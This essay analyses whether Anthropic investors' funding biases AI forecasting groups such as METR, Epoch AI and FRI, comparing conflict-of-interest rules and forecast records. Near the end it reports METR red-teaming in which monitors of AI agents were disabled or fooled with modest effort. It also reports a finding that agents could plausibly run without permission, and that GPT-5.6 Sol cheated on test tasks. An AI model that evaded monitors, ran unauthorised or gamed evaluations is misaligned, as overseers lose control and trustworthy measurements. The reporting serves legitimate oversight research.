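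Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, raised the difficulty that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become reviewers. An organisation that owned no Anthropic shares could appear to meet the condition even if donations from Anthropic employees paid most of its salaries.

Whether such an organisation has a "financial interest" depends on how Anthropic defines the term. Owning shares is the obvious case, so a nonprofit that keeps donated shares would probably have a financial interest, but it might not if it sold them on receipt. A strict definition would also count regular donations from employees, because the reviewer could expect to lose them if a harsh report hurt the company or offended its staff.

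| How the money or shares arrive | METR's rule | Anthropic's condition |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gives directly | Forbids it | Unclear |
| An employee recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund | Forbids it | Unclear |
| An employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipient | Probably allows it | Unclear |
| A former employee gives directly | Probably allows it | Unclear |
| The organisation owns Anthropic shares | Doesn't cover it | Forbids it |

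METR's rule protects better against employees' influence, but it binds only METR. Anthropic's condition could apply to any reviewer, but the company wrote it and can change it. In a comment on Karnofsky's *responsible scaling policy v3*, one reader complained that Anthropic employees had previously described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. A nonprofit that wants to review Anthropic would be safer adopting METR's ban and extending it to former employees who still own shares.

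## How a tie could reach a published forecast

Rules such as METR's cover only some donors. Investors who pay for AI forecasting could affect a published forecast by asking for a different result, deciding which questions get studied, or supporting forecasters who already agree with them. A forecaster could also guess what result the investors want and supply it without being asked. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another.

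### A direct request

Suppose a group is about to publish a forecast that AI will reach some milestone in 2034. Its main funder asks it to change the forecast to 2030, or to delay publication until after a share sale. The group fears losing its next grant, so it either publishes a date its own forecasters don't believe or delays the forecast.

Such a request usually leaves emails or witnesses, and the drafts will differ. If the group publishes its data and code, outsiders can rerun the calculation and get 2034. A forecast that rests on one person's judgement is easier to alter, because there is no calculation to repeat. To alter the result of a survey like FRI's, someone would have to change or leave out other people's answers.

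No such request from Moskovitz, Tuna or Tallinn has become public. Making one would be foolish, because a single leaked email could discredit every forecast the funder had paid for.

The usual safeguard is a clause in the grant agreement that gives the forecaster the final say over what to publish. Editorial independence is one of six questions Epoch AI considers when choosing partners, along with the price and what its staff could learn. Considering independence is a weaker safeguard than having a contractual right to it, so outsiders would have more reason for confidence if Epoch AI also published the terms of its agreements.

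### Guessing what the funder wants

A forecaster who knows that her funder owns Anthropic shares may favor the company without being told to. For example, she may recheck a result before publishing only if it looks bad for the company, while sincerely believing that she is just being careful.

Suppose a forecaster's work contains ten errors that favour the funder and ten that don't, and each check catches half of the remaining errors. If she checks the welcome results once and the unwelcome ones twice, five favourable errors remain but only two or three unfavourable ones. Her published work then leans towards the funder, even though every correction she made was right.

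Evidence that a funder's ties had influenced what a group publishes would have to come from a pattern across many publications, such as unwelcome results that appear late, carry more caveats or never appear. Groups can make the pattern easier to spot by announcing their studies and methods in advance, so that outsiders can count the studies that are never published.

One recent case counts against a strong effect of this kind at METR. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence Anthropic presented, and it recommended a larger and better-designed survey of how the company's staff use its models. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had reasons to be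 gentle, since it needs Anthropic's cooperation and has Tallinn among its supporters. A sceptic can reply that METR still accepted the company's conclusion.

Secure funding reduces the pressure to please a funder. Epoch AI has received general support from Coefficient Giving in every year since 2022, so its staff have probably never gone long without having to ask for more money. The $22.7 million grant of October 2026 could change that, because it would last more than three and a half years at the average rate of the donations Epoch AI listed before that month.

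### The choice of questions

A funder can influence what the public learns by choosing which questions to pay for, without affecting any answer. If donors pay for forecasts of AI capabilities but not of accidents or company profits, journalists and officials will have many forecasts of capabilities and few of the rest, so their overall picture will be lopsided even if every published figure is accurate.

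A forecast also depends on how the question is worded. A milestone defined by test scores usually arrives earlier than one defined by how many businesses use the technology, so two honest forecasters can give very different dates for "advanced AI". Asking what will happen if AI surpasses people by 2030 produces different headlines from asking whether it will.

The interests of Epoch AI's clients shape what it studies. An investment arm of Sequoia paid for research on trends in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error. EPRI, which does research for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch AI on how much power AI training will need. Both subjects are useful to the public, but other clients would have chosen different ones.

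Even a group that avoids taking sides can affect policy through its choice of questions. Epoch AI doesn't recommend policies, but it might estimate how many developers a law would cover at a given threshold of computing power. That estimate could help the law's supporters or its opponents, depending on the number.

Earmarked grants and calls for proposals are often public, so outsiders can see much of this influence, but not the studies that nobody proposed because nobody would pay for them. The best remedy is general support, which makes up most of Coefficient Giving's funding for Epoch AI.

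### Choosing forecasters who already agree

Suppose ten forecasters predict that AI will reach a milestone in 2028, 2030, 2032 and so on up to 2046. Their average is 2037. A funder who expects rapid progress funds the four with the earliest dates, whose average is 2031. If the other six can't find money and stop publishing, the average published forecast moves six years earlier without anyone changing their mind.

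To detect this, outsiders would need to compare successful applicants with rejected ones, but funders rarely publish the rejections. Written reasons for a grant help somewhat. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and explain their choices, one small donor to Epoch AI considered whether its work would intensify competition between AI companies. The donor expected the companies to know more than most people already about the state of the race, and thought it valuable for whoever was in the lead to know they were ahead. The donor was therefore weighing the effects of the research as well as its accuracy.

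A funder may also have a good reason to prefer one camp. If forecasters who expected fast progress have been right more often, choosing them rewards skill. Checking whether they have requires a record of past forecasts, including those by people the funder turned down.

Contracts and editorial safeguards can't prevent this kind of selection, because the forecasters are already free to write what they think. Preventing it takes other funders with different beliefs, or a funder willing to pay people it disagrees with.

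### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Direct request | Guessing | Choice of questions | Selection of grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Stops requests from the recused person | Little effect | Works if it covers the planning of programmes | Works if the remaining decision-makers think differently |
| Sale of the stake | Removes the profit motive | Little effect | Removes the profit motive | Removes the profit motive but not the beliefs |
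| Multi-year unrestricted grants | Strong until renewal | Strong until renewal approaches | Strong | No effect |
| Donor limits | Strong if the group can afford to lose the donor | Partial | Partial | Partial, if the other donors disagree |

Recusal helps when only one official has a conflict. It helps less when the person with the conflict is the donor who supplies all the money, because the forecaster knows whose money it is no matter who signs the grant letter.

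Selling the shares would remove a funder's financial reason to want a particular forecast, but the forecasters would still depend on the funder and have to guess what it wanted.

Multi-year unrestricted grants best protect a group's independence while it is funded. But they can increase bias in which forecasters get funded, because a funder that commits its budget for several years to those it agrees with has less left for others.

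Donor limits can mean refusing certain donors, as METR does, or capping the share that any one donor may provide. Donors other than Coefficient Giving account for only $2.2 million of Epoch AI's listed gifts since 2022. If Epoch AI had capped each donor at half of the total, Coefficient Giving could have given only another $2.2 million, leaving Epoch AI with $4.4 million instead of $50 million. Until more donors appear, a strict cap would mostly reduce the amount of research.

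### Which forecast would help a shareholder

A shareholder who wanted to influence forecasts would first have to know which forecast would raise the share price. A forecast of short timelines seems the obvious choice, because it implies that Anthropic will soon sell much more powerful products. thezvi reads the company's S-1 as basing its business plan on using AI to speed up AI research, and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Investors who came to expect slow progress would have reason to worry about those commitments.

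Share prices seem to respond to signs of AI progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 model releases by leading developers. After adjustment for market-wide movements, the companies most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive by an average of 1.1 percentage points over the three trading days around a release. For releases by other developers, the difference was 0.3 points. Investors may react less to a forecast than to the release of an actual product.

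Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on long-term US government debt fell around the dates of 30 major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Most of the decline came around releases that contributors to a crowdsourced forecast treated as good news about the pace of AI. Investors apparently reacted to the same events as the forecasters, rather than to the forecast itself.

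Investors also read the measurements that forecasters use. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic a high rating for its ability to hold off competitors. It cited independent evaluations and a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. A test result can therefore contribute to an investor's valuation, although PitchBook also relied on sales to businesses.

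The closest known case of a published forecast moving the market came in early 2026, when Citrini Research, a small firm, published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI causes mass unemployment and a 38% fall in the main US share index. The actual index fell 1% the next trading day and regained 0.8% the day after, according to Rennison's *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* points to other causes on the same day, including new US tariffs and an Anthropic tool that threatened part of IBM's business. The report's own effect is therefore unclear, but if it had one, a forecast of very capable AI lowered share prices overall.

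A competitor's fast progress can also hurt a developer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35.1% when a rival released its Kimi K3 model, though it notes that other important news came out during the same days.

The larger risk for shareholders is regulation. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that a serious AI accident at any developer could lead to public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that harm Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). Forecasts that dangerous AI is near could strengthen the case for such rules before any accident happens.

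On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, fear that the new Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centres wiped more than $2 trillion off the stock market, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares had valued the company at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion, but after the sell-off they discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The drop shows that fear of regulation can cost shareholders a lot of money, although in this case an election caused it rather than a forecast.

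News about regulation isn't always bad for AI developers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that investors want a higher return for holding shares exposed to news about AI policy. It treats some of that news as making policy clearer, because companies may find it easier to plan for a known rule than a possible one. Anthropic might also gain from a law that burdened its competitors more than it burdened Anthropic.

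### What a forecast could be worth

The financial incentive comes down to a simple formula:

gain = stake × change in company value

If a forecast raised Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion by 0.1%, or $1.5 billion, a foundation that owned 0.8% of the company would gain $12 million. The Moskovitz and Tuna stake, at the lower estimate of $3 billion, would gain $3 million. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such an effect.

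An effect of this size would also be almost impossible to detect. At the offer price, 0.1% is about eight cents a share, while on Anthropic's first day of trading the price fell almost $18 from its high to its close.

The same formula shows why the direction is uncertain. Suppose a forecast of short timelines adds 0.3% to Anthropic's value by making investors expect higher profits, but also makes a strict law more likely, and that law would cut the company's value by 20%. If the chance of the law rises by one percentage point, shareholders lose 0.2% on average and still gain 0.1% overall. If it rises by two points, they lose 0.4%, and the foundation is $12 million worse off. A shareholder would need to predict the political reaction quite precisely to know which forecast to pay for.

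The cost of a grant doesn't rule out a financial motive for making it. To earn back a grant as large as the one Epoch AI received in October 2026, a foundation with a $12 billion stake in Anthropic would need the forecast to raise the company's value by about 0.19%. And because a foundation has to give away part of its assets every year, a grant that also helped its investments would cost it little extra.

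The best forecast for a shareholder would probably be one in which AI becomes very profitable soon and frightens nobody.

### One belief behind both

Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years has a reason both to buy shares in AI companies and to fund research on when this will happen and how to prepare. The same people would then often do both, even if neither activity influenced the other, because the belief is what statisticians call a common cause.

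Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fits this description. He built a hedge fund around the expectation of AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can. According to Fortune (2026), the fund controlled over $1.5 billion by 2025, which it invested in listed companies likely to benefit from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. In January 2025 he gave Epoch AI $200,000 to try out a new test for AI models.

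His case also shows that an investor may want accurate forecasts. A hedge fund can buy or sell whenever it learns something, so it profits from accurate information about AI whether the news is good or bad. A distorted test would mislead the fund along with everyone else. Anthropic's early investors had less use for bad news because they could not easily sell before the listing.

The order of events supports the common-cause account for the largest funders. In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, Open Philanthropy was already planning for transformative AI within 20 years, and Tallinn was concerned about AI even earlier. The shares can't have created those beliefs, but they could have helped to preserve them, since people are slow to give up an idea that has made them rich. The order is less clear for Tuna, who became convinced of the urgency more gradually.

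If a funder sold its AI shares and kept supporting the same kind of forecaster, that would favour the common-cause account. A change in its grants soon after the sale would suggest that its financial interest had influenced them. Donors who share the belief but own no AI shares offer another comparison, although few of them give on the same scale.

Both accounts can be true, and a common cause can still produce a biased set of forecasts. Suppose two donors have $100 million each. One expects fast progress and buys Anthropic shares at the September 2025 valuation, while the other is sceptical and keeps cash. By the listing, the first donor has nearly nine-tenths of their combined money, even after dilution. If each funds forecasters who share their view, the part of the field that expects fast progress will grow much faster, even if nobody does anything wrong.

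### Mission hedging

Some charities have a reason to own shares in the industry that worries them. Roth Tran (2019) introduced this idea as "mission hedging" in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. For example, a foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares. If the world burns more oil than expected, climate change gets worse, but the foundation has more money to deal with it.

The argument depends on how money and need move together:

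expected good = average money × average good per dollar + covariance of the two

Covariance is positive if the charity tends to have more money when each dollar does more good. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A charity with $100 million in safe assets does 200 million units of good on average. If it instead owns AI shares worth $150 million in the fast case and $50 million in the slow one, it still has $100 million on average but does an average of 250 million units of good.

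The result reverses if money is less useful when AI advances fast, perhaps because there is too little time to spend it or because other donors start giving. If a dollar does one unit of good in the fast case and three in the slow one, the charity with AI shares averages only 150 million units.

The hedge may also be expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy AI shares to protect themselves against losing their income to AI. Their demand pushes up the price, which lowers the return for later buyers. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and he lists several errors in it, so it is more useful as an explanation of the mechanism than as an estimate of the cost. In the example above, the charity would still do better with AI shares unless their average value was more than a fifth lower than that of the safe assets.

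Epoch AI uses a version of this argument to explain why it holds semiconductor and AI stocks, writing that any gains increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most." Epoch AI's earlier statement, in *Our Funding*, gave nearly the same explanation under the heading "Conflict of Interest". In the newer one, Epoch AI answers the question "Do you invest in AI?" and adds that the stocks are part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI doesn't give the stocks' value or name the companies.

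Epoch AI's work plausibly matters more when AI advances quickly, because governments then have to make decisions with little time to gather their own data. But its donors already give it much of the protection that AI shares would offer, since the people behind most of its funding become richer and can give more when AI companies do well. If AI shares crash, Epoch AI could lose part of its reserves just as its grants shrink. It may therefore have more reason to keep its savings in something unrelated to AI.

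The hedge also necessarily creates a conflict of interest, because it works only if the shares rise when AI progress is fast, and Epoch AI measures AI progress. The sums are probably small. If Epoch AI owned $1 million of a company's shares and one of its reports raised the price by 0.1%, it would gain $1,000. A ban on trading shortly before and after a publication would address most of the remaining concern.

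For funders, mission hedging is an argument against selling their shares. It suits Tallinn, who gives mainly to reduce the risks of AI, better than Good Ventures, which also spends heavily on global health. Roth Tran called it "a specific strategy for specific foundations" in an article by the American Economic Association (2019). A foundation that accepts the argument could hold shares in a mix of chip, power and technology companies instead of Anthropic. Those shares would also tend to gain from fast progress, but would give the foundation less reason to care how forecasters rate one developer.

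## Do the forecasts favour the developers?

If investors' money had biased AI forecasts in Anthropic's favour, the published record should show some sign of it. Groups funded by Anthropic investors would expect useful AI sooner than other forecasters do. They would usually err by predicting too much progress or revenue. They would publish few results that embarrass developers, and would treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI.

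These signs would not prove bias, since people who sincerely expect rapid progress would make the same forecasts without a grant. But if the signs are missing, a large bias is less likely.

### Dates twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project gets much of its money from Tallinn's fund, and FRI appears to get most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Both groups therefore depend on Anthropic investors, yet their best-known forecasts are far apart.

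*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, meaning each thought there was an even chance that the coder would exist by then. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its expert panel the same spring, and the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

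| | Automated coder | FRI's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Software engineering at an AI company | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost limit | None stated | Five times the cost of human labour |
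| Condition | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |

An automated coder could exist for years while people still outperformed AI in law or accounting, so one person could believe both forecasts. The gap is also wider because Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, as they clarified in August 2026, whereas FRI's panelists had to allow for new laws and anything else that might delay it.

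FRI's median date of 2050 is also earlier than an unconditional median would be. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date assuming that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. Both estimates are approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 may come from different experts.

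Different definitions explain only part of the gap. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Adding those intervals to their April medians gives roughly 2029 and 2032 for AI far more capable than FRI's definition requires. The two groups, which both take money from Anthropic investors, still disagree by about two decades.

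Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was earlier than either. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of being right. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among those who commented on a draft of that piece. Kokotajlo and colleagues later wrote that some company researchers they respect expect automated AI research sooner than they themselves do. Kokotajlo's group gave those opinions a little weight but didn't adopt the earlier dates.

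The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel includes 68 economists, 54 of them professors, and 119 people who work on AI policy at organisations including RAND and Epoch AI. Most of the economists probably have little stake in Coefficient Giving's future grants, but some of the policy researchers work for organisations it funds.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

Both groups have made predictions about METR's time horizon, which allows a better comparison because the measure is the same. FRI asked its panel to predict the longest horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the median expert's forecast implies a doubling about every seven months.

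In the same month, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. From the same starting point, those rates would lead to about 6.4 and 5.5 hours, respectively, by the end of the year.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This one model accounted for most of the growth that FRI's experts expected over the rest of the year. That is evidence for the faster forecast, although a single model can be above the trend.

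The faster forecast was not unusual either. Traders on Manifold, a website for betting play money on future events, gave a 53% chance that the doubling time for 2026 would be under four months, according to a copy of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast was slightly slower. The traders are not a fully independent check, because many probably read the same forecasts.

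The difference between four months and seven is much smaller than the difference between 2030 and 2050. Two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about AGI if one thinks the tests are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. The gap between the two groups' AGI dates may therefore come mostly from their assumptions about how test results relate to performance in real jobs.

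### How fast AI 2027 ran ahead of events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. For each numerical prediction, they expressed actual progress as a multiple of the predicted pace, so 0.5 meant half as fast. They then averaged these multiples within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and combined the categories.

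The grade depends on that choice. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. If they had been trying to flatter their own record, they would have chosen the higher figure.

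*AI 2027* overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

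Part of the excess came from an error in the project's original graph of time horizons, the version readers saw in 2025. Real progress was 66% as fast as the curve on that graph, but 104% as fast as a corrected curve for the same scenario.

The low grade also makes the forecasters look worse than they were. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Lifland himself expected a comparable coding milestone in 2030, later than both the scenario's date and his own model's date of December 2028. He has since written that 2030 looks more accurate.

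In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the improvement may come from their dropping old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The scenario had predicted much too fast a rise in one of those scores. The project grades its own predictions each time, but it publishes a spreadsheet of the predictions from the first grading, so readers can calculate the average in other ways.

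### Numbers from Anthropic's staff

The August forecast relies partly on data from a developer. Its main method extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In surveys of Anthropic employees, this factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. In the simple version of the method, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

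Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the target about 21 months away, in May 2028. Using the employees' figure of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling time that the team derived from the surveys puts it about nine months away, in May 2027. Accepting Anthropic's numbers would have brought the date forward by a year.

Lifland and colleagues did not accept employees' estimates of how much AI helps them as they stood, because they thought the estimates were probably too high. They also acknowledged that they might have chosen their parameters to confirm what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results first. Flattering company data could bias the forecast even if Tallinn had never funded the project.

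### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has mostly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

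FRI had not yet formally scored the question, since 2026 had barely begun, but it reported that the final answer could not be lower than 33%. The test is also small. One reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them.

Other FRI results are similar. In 2022 FRI brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on risks to humanity. It later scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They had overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every technology.

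Critics have complained that FRI presents its surveys in a way that leans towards faster AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that an FRI blog post made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has its own reason to dispute claims that AI will soon match them. FRI also revised its first report on the LEAP panel after critics found that it had misdescribed the answers to one question, according to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*. The panelists had predicted how the panel would later vote, rather than giving their own probabilities.

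If Anthropic investors were pushing the groups they fund towards fast forecasts, they failed with FRI's panel. The AI Futures Project's errors are closer to what such pressure would produce, but it has a different funder and its forecasts come from its own staff instead of a panel. Either difference could explain why the two groups' records differ.

### One survey, the same questions for everyone

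The fairest comparison comes from a survey in which more than 400 people predicted, in late 2024 and early 2025, how AI would develop during 2025. The organisers recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter. As a group they expected fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
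| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

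The largest errors made the developers look like a worse investment than they were. The respondents expected far less revenue than the companies earned and far more public concern than there was, and such concern could have led to regulation. Epoch AI attributes part of the revenue error, though not most of it, to an outdated baseline.

Three employees of the AI Futures Project let the organisers publish their names and scores. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) lists Jonas Vollmer in 10th place, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Kokotajlo in 41st. They were therefore more accurate than about nine-tenths of the other respondents, most of whom had no comparable grant. But each overestimated progress on the question where he did worst relative to the others.

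This is weak evidence that the forecasts lean slightly towards fast progress, though their overall record is good. The ranking may overstate the project's forecasting skill, because staff with poor scores could stay anonymous. Lifland kept his own name off the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. A single year of test scores could not show which group was right about the longer term.

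Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, came third. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed more than 100 hours instead. She had predicted progress that was too fast one year and too slow the next, although she worked for a funder or forecaster with Anthropic ties throughout.

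People who own or run developers have made much bolder predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as saying that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and judges the claim mostly false.

### METR's trial with programmers

A 2025 METR study found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, a result unfavourable to AI companies. The 16 programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used a coding tool that ran Anthropic's Claude models. They believed afterwards that AI had saved them time.

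The trial is the best single piece of evidence against bias in METR's work. Coding was becoming Anthropic's main business, and the result suggested that experienced buyers might be wrong about the benefits of AI coding tools. It was also awkward for donors who expected AI to accelerate AI research. METR's warnings about dangerous AI are weaker evidence that it can resist its funders, because such warnings can please donors who worry about AI risk.

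In response to the trial, the AI Futures Project explained that *AI 2027* had assumed more speed-up in early 2025 than the evidence supported, because METR had not yet published its findings. The group later lowered its estimate of the speed-up, which made its own scenario look further behind schedule.

METR repeated the study and found that programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. This result was more favourable to AI developers, and METR said the true effect was probably larger. It argued that programmers were reluctant to take part if they might have to work without AI, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which would have left the study with too many tasks on which AI made little difference. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) adds that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time per task harder to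 interpret.

METR suggested an upward correction to its modest result, but the correction addressed a real problem, and METR still published the low numbers. The tools had also improved a great deal since the first trial, so a change in the result is no reason for suspicion.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The mistake involved regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction in its public log.

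The correction made the newest models look less capable at a time when Anthropic and its competitors could have used the higher numbers to impress investors, so publishing it is evidence against bias. However, the original mistake had favoured the developers, as had the error in the *AI 2027* graph. Two unrelated errors would point in the same direction half the time by chance, so these two are only weak evidence of a pattern.

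The log also shows no obvious favouritism in which models METR measures. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. A list, apparently from May, of recent models without a measurement included one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

METR has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to catch misbehaviour by their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week test at OpenAI, conducted with a partner from Redwood Research. That test also found a number of new vulnerabilities. Neither company looks clearly better in the summaries of the two tests in METR's *Updates*.

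According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the METR researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors "with modest effort", but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes. The wider study, which also covered Google and Meta, concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission on a small scale, though not the ability to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

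METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports vary in severity. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine its users or developers. METR found that the second version generally presented its evidence clearly. METR also suggested further analysis in some places.

METR was much harsher in its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), where it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. METR said that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and advised people to read the original.

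In June, METR reported an equally awkward finding for OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on METR's test tasks. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR could have favoured or harmed OpenAI by publishing only one of those numbers, but it published both and warned that the result depended heavily on how runs with cheating were scored.

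METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve that post because METR had received confidential information. Readers can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI refused to approve. The approval requirement gave OpenAI more direct influence over a publication than any known shareholder has had.

METR's list has five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, but only one similar review for OpenAI, which covers its methods for testing the open model gpt-oss. The imbalance could mean that METR examines Anthropic more strictly, that the two have a closer relationship, or just that Anthropic publishes more reports and invites METR to review them. A fair comparison would need reviews of similar reports from both companies, preferably by people who didn't know which company had written each report.

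### Why a small bias would not show

Honest forecasters disagree so much that a handful of groups can't reveal a modest effect of funding. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed for a good chance of detecting one:

groups needed on each side ≈ 16 × (spread of forecasts ÷ size of bias)²

If AGI dates from different groups have a standard deviation of eight years, and money from Anthropic investors brings a group's date forward by two years, detecting the effect would take about 256 funded groups and 256 unfunded ones. Even a ten-year bias would take about ten of each to detect. Five forecasting groups produce most of the work discussed here, and all five have had support that traces back to an Anthropic investor.

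The errors in each group's predictions are related, which limits how much we can learn from scoring many of them. If a new training method makes every model better at coding, all the forecasts of coding scores will be too low. Fifteen predictions in *AI 2027* therefore provide much less information than fifteen independent ones would.

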